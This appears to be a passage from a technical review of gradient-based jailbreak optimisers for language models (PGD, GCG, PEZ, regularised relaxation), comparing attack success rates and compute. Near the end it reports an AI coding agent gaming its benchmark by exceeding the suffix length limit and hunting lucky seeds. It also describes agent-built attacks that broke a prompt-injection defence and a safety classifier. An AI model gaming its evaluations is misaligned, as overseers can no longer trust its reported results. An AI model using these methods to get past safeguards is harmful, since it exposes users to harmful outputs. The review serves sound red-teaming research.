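PGD and GCG performed about equally well after a minute, as the difference of four requests in 100 could be chance. Geisler and colleagues' claim that PGD is up to ten times faster is about the time needed to reach the same result in longer runs on several models. The times for PGD are averages over 25 prompts attacked in parallel. A batch that uses 60 seconds per prompt takes 25 minutes, so an attacker with a single request would not get the same speed.

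The comparison favours PGD in other ways. PGD's developers ran the comparison, after testing 128 PGD settings on 50 of the prompts. They tuned GBDA at least as much but describe no tuning for GCG, and limited memory forced them to test 256 candidates per GCG step instead of the usual 512. An attack again counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases.

Even so, the result makes it unlikely that PEZ failed because of relaxation. In 2023, PEZ had 16 runs of 500 steps on Vicuna and succeeded on 11% of single behaviours. PGD did far better with about 1,690 steps. GBDA's rise from 4% to 40% between the two studies suggests that tuning and longer runs matter a great deal for gradient methods. Geisler and colleagues describe GBDA as virtually unable to fool aligned models, which does not fit their own 40% figure.

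It is less clear which part of PGD makes the difference. In their abstract, Geisler and colleagues credit careful control of relaxation error. But with both the entropy projection and the feature that lets the suffix length vary removed, the average loss was 0.092 ± 0.014, compared with 0.078 ± 0.009 for the full method. That gap is smaller than its standard error if the two averages are independent. Geisler and colleagues conclude from this test that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation. The gain may come from optimising the weights directly, without noise or a softmax.

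*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) uses two penalties instead of a hard limit. One controls the entropy of the token mixture at each position. The other penalizes the distance between the mixture and its most probable token, which pushes each position towards a single token.

### Free vectors with a penalty

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, go back to an ordinary soft prompt and add a penalty to its loss:

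L(P) + (λ/2) Σ_i ‖p_i − ē‖²

Here p_i is the vector at position i, ē is the average of all token embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the end, the method rounds the finished soft prompt by replacing every vector with the nearest token embedding.

The penalty keeps the vectors in the region where embeddings lie, but does not pull them towards any particular token. In the two-token example, the misleading low loss is at 1, which is also the average embedding, so the penalty would hold the vector there. It should help mainly when vectors drift very far from every token.

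In practice, the average embedding is close to zero, and Chacko and colleagues apply the penalty through weight decay, which shrinks the vectors slightly at each step. PEZ's image experiments also used weight decay, through the AdamW optimiser. The main remaining difference is that regularised relaxation computes the gradient at the soft prompt, while PEZ computes it at the soft prompt's projection.

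Chacko and colleagues tested five open chat models on 200 requests each, 50 from each of four collections. They counted an attack as successful only if one model classified the answer as a harmful response to the request and another gave it a high harmfulness score. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The column for rounded soft prompts shows results for an earlier method without the penalty, with the same final rounding step added by Chacko and colleagues.

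| Model | GCG | PGD | Rounded soft prompt | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.0 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 45.0 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 42.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 42.0 |

Regularised relaxation matched or beat GCG on every model, and Chacko and colleagues report that it was two orders of magnitude faster. This is plausible because, although every gradient method ran for 250 steps, GCG evaluates 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 in total, while regularised relaxation needs only 250 forward and backward passes.

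Equal step counts put PGD at a disadvantage. Its developers tuned it with runs of 1,000 steps, and at their reported speed 250 steps take about nine seconds. Chacko and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD because no public code was available. They used the same PGD step size on all models but chose a separate learning rate for their own method on each model. The comparison also lacks a direct-request baseline, which matters for models such as Mistral that often comply without an attack.

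Weight decay accounts for only part of the gain. Without it, the method succeeded on 26.5% of requests with Llama-2 and 17.5% with Vicuna. With a decay of 0.1, twice the value in the main test, it reached 34.5% and 36.0%. On Llama-2, most of the improvement over the rounded soft prompt's 5.0% must come from something else, perhaps the noise added to the starting vectors or the decreasing learning rate.

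### The Claudini comparison

*Claudini* (2026), a study by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, tested PEZ and more than 30 other methods with the same amount of computation each. Its main purpose was to find out whether an AI agent could design better attack optimisers, and the existing methods served as a baseline. Jonas Geiping, one of PEZ's developers, is a co-author.

Each method had to find 15 tokens that make a model produce a random sequence of 10 tokens. Because the targets are random, a method cannot benefit from their meaning. The prompt has room for an instruction to repeat the target, so a solution is known to exist, and a loss that stays high means the search has failed. When a model refuses a harmful request, it could also mean that the model is robust.

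The budget was 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per attack. *Claudini* estimates 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. For a model with seven billion parameters and a total of 25 tokens, this gives roughly:

PEZ: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹² operations per step, or 95,000 steps

GCG: (512 × 2 + 6) × 7 × 10⁹ × 25 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per step, or 555 steps

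GCG had about as many steps as in 2023, but PEZ could compute about 95,000 gradients, up from 8,000. These estimates ignore any extra tokens from the chat format, which would lower both counts by the same proportion.

The next table shows the average loss on targets that the agent had not seen. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target's tokens, but its algorithms use the average per token, and the size of the figures also fits an average better. ADC is another relaxation method. I-GCG-LSGM, the best existing method, is a variant of GCG that rescales some of the gradients inside the model. PEZ's average here is the mean of its five scores. Gemma-2 has two billion parameters, and the other models have seven or eight billion.

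| Optimiser | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma | Gemma-2 | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent design | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
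| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | 17.75 | 13.53 | 20.80 | 16.03 | 14.27 | 16.48 |

PEZ ranked 25th of the 33 existing methods and variants in the full ranking. On Llama-2, assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens would give a loss of log 32,000 ≈ 10.4, slightly lower than PEZ's 10.86. On Llama-3, which has about 128,000 tokens, the equal-probability loss would be 11.8, compared with 12.45 for PEZ. The search may still have lowered the loss, since a model often assigns a random token less than an equal share of the probability, but the resulting prompts were far from forcing the targets.

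With equal computation, PEZ's average loss was still 6.8 higher than GCG's, so the unequal budget of 2023 cannot be the main reason PEZ failed on exact strings. The result is weaker evidence about harmful requests, because many different prompts can succeed there and *Claudini* did not run PEZ with an equal budget on the 2023 test.

Gemma-2-2B is an exception, where PEZ scored 3.66, better than AutoPrompt and GBDA but behind GCG. The smaller model allowed roughly three times as many steps for the same budget, which may have helped PEZ, but GBDA had the same advantage and gained less.

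PGD and ADC scored almost the same as GCG, so a relaxation can compete with a search over real tokens. Regularised relaxation, which beat GCG in its developers' test, came second to last. A target that is an exact random string probably tolerates less rounding error than a request that needs only some form of compliance. *Claudini* warns that a method with a poor rank may be strong on other tasks. The study removed parts designed for harmful requests from several methods, but PEZ and regularised relaxation had no such parts.

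Default settings may also understate PEZ's performance. *Claudini* ran an automatic search over the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials each on Qwen-2.5-7B. This improved GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26 but worsened ADC's from 4.47 to 6.03, because the settings that suited Qwen did badly on Llama-2. PEZ's rank suggests it was among the 25, but *Claudini* reports final scores for only the 12 tuned versions that did best, which do not include PEZ.

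### What the agent built

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. It read the existing methods and their scores, wrote a new optimiser, tested it and repeated this about 100 times. It developed its designs on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B were used only for the final test.

Its best designs combined known ideas by adding the gradient rescaling from I-GCG-LSGM to ADC, which mixes many tokens at first and gradually restricts each position to fewer. Much of the remaining work was adjusting settings. A separate run with another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination. *Claudini* found no fundamentally new algorithm, and the agent did much worse when it started with only GCG instead of the full library.

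These designs also worked on a task the agent had not developed them for. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, but the best design made it obey such an instruction in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. In a separate run against a safety classifier from OpenAI, the agent's best method had a success rate of 80%, and the best existing one had 48%. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gave 40% for the agent's method and at most 10% for existing ones, so the baseline also changed a lot between versions of the study.

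Late in one run, the agent began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each search from the previous best answer. These tricks reduced the loss on the training example but did not help on new ones.

In one failed attempt, the agent added a straight-through gradient like PEZ's to ADC. That version had a loss of 11.9, compared with 0.12 for the agent's best design. The agent tried it only once and did not tune it, and two unrelated changes to ADC had similar losses of 10.7 and 12.1. The result is consistent with the idea that PEZ's weakness comes from where it computes the gradient, but a fair test would tune both versions and change nothing else.
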